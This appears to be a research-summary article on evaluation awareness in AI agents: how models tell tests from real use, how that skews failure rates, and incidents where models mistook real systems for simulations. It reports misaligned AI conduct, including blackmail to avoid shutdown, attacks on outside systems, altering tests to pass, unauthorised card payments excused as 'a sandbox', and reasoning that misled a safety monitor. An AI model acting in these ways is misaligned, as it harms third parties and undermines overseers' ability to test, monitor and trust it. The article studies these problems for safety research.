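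The wording of a task can change the failure rate as much as the choice of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Testing only the second version would have given a rate 30 times lower than testing only the first.

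Tests can also overstate how much a change to a model will raise failure rates in real use. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. Unsafe messages about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports no increase when the company tried the new model on real users. OpenAI was still investigating the discrepancy when it released the model. Real conversations may rarely resemble the difficult test conversations, or the trial may have been too small to detect a rare problem.

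### Failures too rare to sample

Even when a test replays real use, the number of runs limits how low a failure rate it can establish. Neither model took a level 4 action in the 54,218 replayed tasks. By the rule for clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 0.0055%, or 55 such actions in a million tasks. This bound applies to tasks of this kind and to actions that the monitor can recognize.

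Looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind once it had appeared ten times. Because the count varies by chance, they calculated that a new kind would have to occur about 20 times on average in their 700,000 conversations, or once in 35,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but they could have missed rarer ones. For known problems, OpenAI puts the limit of the method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

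Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky cases more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose that 2% of real coding tasks are clean-ups, and that an agent makes a destructive mistake in one of every 1,000 clean-ups and one of every 100,000 other tasks. The overall rate is about 3 in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would include about 2,000 clean-ups and produce about three destructive mistakes, too few for a reliable estimate. If half of the sample were clean-ups, they would produce about 50. The testers would then multiply the clean-up rate by 2% and the rate for other tasks by 98%, to match their shares of real work, and add the results.

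The same correction could work for machines. A company could build test images with relocated folders, junctions or an old version of a program, measure the failure rate in each, and weight the results by how common each condition is among its users. But the testers have to know which conditions to include. If they don't think of junctions, their estimate will miss the failures junctions cause, even if they test every other condition.

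## Do agents behave differently when their surroundings look like a test?

Some agents do. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Models that think they are being tested sometimes behave better than they otherwise would, which makes them look safer than they are. At other times they behave worse, apparently because they assume nothing real is at stake. If real work ran in the same clean images as tests, agents would find it harder to tell the two apart. Tests would then predict real behaviour better, but agents might treat real work as practice.

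### How a clean image gives a test away

A fresh image can look like a test to an agent. The project's history may be a single commit made that morning, the home folder may be empty, and the shell may have no record of earlier commands. A newly rented server looks much the same, so these signs don't prove that the agent is being tested. A request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py` is a stronger hint. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own runs into tests and real use, its reasoning relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as that file name or a question worded like an exam.

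In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to remove such hints. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario, simulates the user and the computer, and observes how another model behaves. A judging model then compared a Petri session with a real coding session and chose which was real. It chose the Petri session only 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with, the figure rose to 32.8%; random guessing would give 50%. The judge also described the Petri session as "too clean" much less often.

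The task itself can also reveal a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the task from that of the surroundings. The researchers built a close imitation of Claude Code and gave it tasks summarized from the real sessions of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most models did worse than chance at telling these imitations from the real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when tasks in the same imitation gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model found those sessions more test-like than real ones.

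Kissane and colleagues found the same limit with a scenario in which the agent could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting the scenario raised the share of fooled judgements from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%. An image that looks used can therefore disguise an ordinary coding test, but it does little to disguise one built around an implausible temptation.

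### Detecting a test and mentioning it

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each run and labelled it as a test or real use. One monitor checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the work will be checked or graded.

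| Runs by GPT-5.2 | Labelled as a test | Awareness stated in the reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment (replayed conversations) | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Alignment tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
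| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The first column measures the detector's ability to recognize a test when asked directly. An agent fixing a bug may never consider whether it is being tested. On SWE-bench, the detector recognized every run as a test, but the monitor found no run in which the model said so while working.

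The gap between 100% and 5.38% probably overstates how easily a coding agent can tell a benchmark from a real coding job. The real conversations included no Codex sessions, so the SWE-bench runs may have stood out partly because they were coding sessions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 records of tests and real use, including 145 real agent sessions, mostly coding. They scored each record by the share of a model's answers that called it a test. The models' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

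Some of this ability may have little to do with the environment. Every judging model found sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the identity of the model that wrote a real session explained 11% of the variation in scores. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Even an agent that is good at recognizing tests would often mistake real work for a test, because real work is much more common than testing. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a test, and an agent recognizes every test but also mistakes 5.38% of real jobs for tests. In 100,000 runs, it would identify all 100 tests but also suspect about 5,375 real jobs. About 98% of its suspicions would be wrong, so if suspecting a test made it careless, most of the jobs affected would be real.

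### Awareness that the reasoning does not show

A model's statements that it is being tested are easy to monitor, but they are a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such statements with internal signs of recognition in six open-weight models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish test questions from real conversations. The probe did better than chance in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a question hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test (correlation below 0.19).

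However, the probe may not have been measuring awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes mostly respond to the structured layout of benchmark questions and fail on questions written in free form. A model can recognize a multiple-choice layout without concluding that its actions have no consequences.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, avoided this problem by looking at behaviour. They trained coding models to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in situations that resembled a test. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like situations, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the models were trained to do this, the experiment does not show that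 ordinary models behave similarly. It does show that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, this is only weak evidence that the model is ignoring the signs of one.

### Does suspicion change conduct?

*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, gave an early indication that agents behave differently when their surroundings look like a test. Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In one version, the instructions told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

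The model itself judged whether it was being tested, so the comparison does not prove that this belief caused the difference. A run that began cautiously might have been more likely to end in both suspicion and restraint. Later experiments directly weakened patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that weakening a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more.

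Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the model's system card, as quoted in a discussion on researcher Igor Ivanov's page, weakening one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Weakening other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

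Other experiments found the opposite, that models behaved worse when prompts seemed artificial. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. Refusals then rose by 12.82% and deception fell, with the largest drop (29.11%) in Claude 4.1 Opus.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in what models take a test to be measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. A blackmail scenario looks like a test of character, whereas a clean image with a bug and a `solution.py` looks like a test of skill. An agent in that image might therefore push harder to finish the task instead of taking more care. However, the Qwen result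 concerns answers to prompts, not work on a computer.

Making a session more realistic can also have no measurable effect on an agent's behavior. In Kissane and colleagues' sessions, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The model altered the tests about as often in the more realistic sessions as in the others. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic sessions, but the margins of error were large. Even the realistic sessions fooled the judge less than a third of the time, so a bigger effect could still appear when a model is nearly certain that its work is real.

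### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite error and mistake something real for part of a test. Anthropic analysed four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet, and they acted on other organizations' systems.

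It was reasonable to believe the instructions at first, but two of the models mishandled the evidence that followed. Claude Mythos 5 came across real web domains and described them as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Almost anything can be made to fit that explanation, because a more convincing detail can be taken as a sign of a better simulation. An unreleased research model did test whether its internet was real, but concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It counted one reply as evidence of simulation because 0.155 seconds seemed too fast.

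To check whether the models could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of each model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run. The copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had followed only 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the systems were real. For the research model's period of testing, the figures were 66% and 31%. The models could recognize the evidence, but they read it differently when they had a task to finish and had already worked on it for hours.

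Anthropic also paused the record of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. This fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when it carried out the plan. The answers are an imperfect measure of what Mythos 5 believed, because it acknowledged possible harm twice as often (27% instead of 13%) when Anthropic promised that its operators would not read the reply.

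The most informative experiments edited the record just before an important decision and let the model continue from there.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Share that carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the same route; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
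| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's details with fictitious ones | 100% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for a long-established business | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system forbidding access | about 23% |
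| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The rates can't be compared between models, because the decisions differed and "carrying on" ranged from reading public pages to breaking in. Comparing rates within each model does show what made a difference. Mythos 5 said the system might be real in about 11% of runs without signs of reality and 88% of runs with them, but it acted just as often in both, so recognizing real systems better would not have been enough to stop it.

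When asked, Opus 4.7 usually agreed that the company was real, but it wrongly assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore had no effect, but information about permission did. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings simulated, but it assumed that the outside systems were part of the exercise.

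Anthropic did not find a definite cause, but it suggests that, because many training environments are simulations, its models "may be biased towards concluding they are in one whenever they are uncertain". In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program was fake. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The model was right about the sandbox, and the payment harmed nobody. Destructive habits are similarly harmless in disposable containers, and training there may leave them uncorrected. But the model made such excuses less often as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them.

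An agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones can also mislead the software that supervises it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic therefore cannot tell from these runs how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

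### When real work runs in the same images

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* points out that an alignment test is reassuring only if the model cannot reliably tell it from real use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested. Some researchers therefore want tests to resemble real use. Ivanov accepts that a model may then suspect a test during real work, and considers this a tolerable side effect. Souly and colleagues argue that if tests and real use contain the same tasks, a task that arouses suspicion in one will arouse it in the other, so the test still represents real use.

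How tolerable the side effect is depends on what suspicion does to the agent. Let *t* be the share of tests that the agent takes for tests, and *u* the share of real jobs that it takes for tests. Let *h*<sub>S</sub> be its rate of harmful mistakes when it suspects a test, and *h*<sub>R</sub> the rate when it thinks the work is real. Then:

rate measured in tests = *t* × *h*<sub>S</sub> + (1 − *t*) × *h*<sub>R</sub>

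rate in real use = *u* × *h*<sub>S</sub> + (1 − *u*) × *h*<sub>R</sub>

difference = (*t* − *u*) × (*h*<sub>S</sub> − *h*<sub>R</sub>)

The difference disappears when *t* equals *u*, so tests that the agent cannot distinguish from real work give an accurate rate. The equations leave out any other effect of the environment. In the invented example below, the agent at first recognizes 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real jobs for tests. After the operator moves real work into the test image, the agent suspects a test half the time during both tests and real work.

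| Effect of suspicion | Before: rate in tests | Before: rate in real use | After: rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful (*h*<sub>S</sub> = 1%, *h*<sub>R</sub> = 5%) | 1.2% | 4.8% | 3% |
| More careless (*h*<sub>S</sub> = 5%, *h*<sub>R</sub> = 1%) | 4.8% | 1.2% | 3% |

The tests become accurate in both rows, but harmful mistakes in real use become less common only if the agent is more careful when it suspects it is being tested. If suspicion makes it careless, the rate of these mistakes rises from 1.2% to 3%.

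Testers can avoid this risk by changing the tests instead. Making tests look like real work lowers *t* without changing *u*, so the measurement improves without affecting how agents behave in real work. Most of the evidence for the benefit comes from work of this kind, including the AI Security Institute's imitation of Claude Code and OpenAI's replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. No published experiment appears to have moved real work into test images and measured whether the tests became better predictors.

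The evidence that agents would treat real work as practice is also indirect. Models do sometimes mistake real use for a test. In Kissane and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests. When given real but harmful requests from the WildChat collection, it and Claude Haiku 4.5 each mentioned a possible test in about 1% of replies. In the Anthropic incidents, models that wrongly believed they were in a simulation acted with serious recklessness, but they had been told in their instructions that they were in one, which is a much stronger cue than an empty home folder. Nobody seems to have measured whether an agent takes less care of real files merely because they sit in a standard image.

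An operator could keep the standard image and tell the agent plainly that the data is real. In Anthropic's edited records, plain statements worked where subtler signs failed. But testers would want to put the same statement in their simulations to make them realistic, and a model trained on many such false statements might learn to discount them.

An agent can follow instructions about permission without deciding whether its surroundings are real. The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely, although the note's position in the record may matter. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. An agent on a long task can take hundreds of steps, so the harness would have to repeat the reminder or enforce the limit itself.
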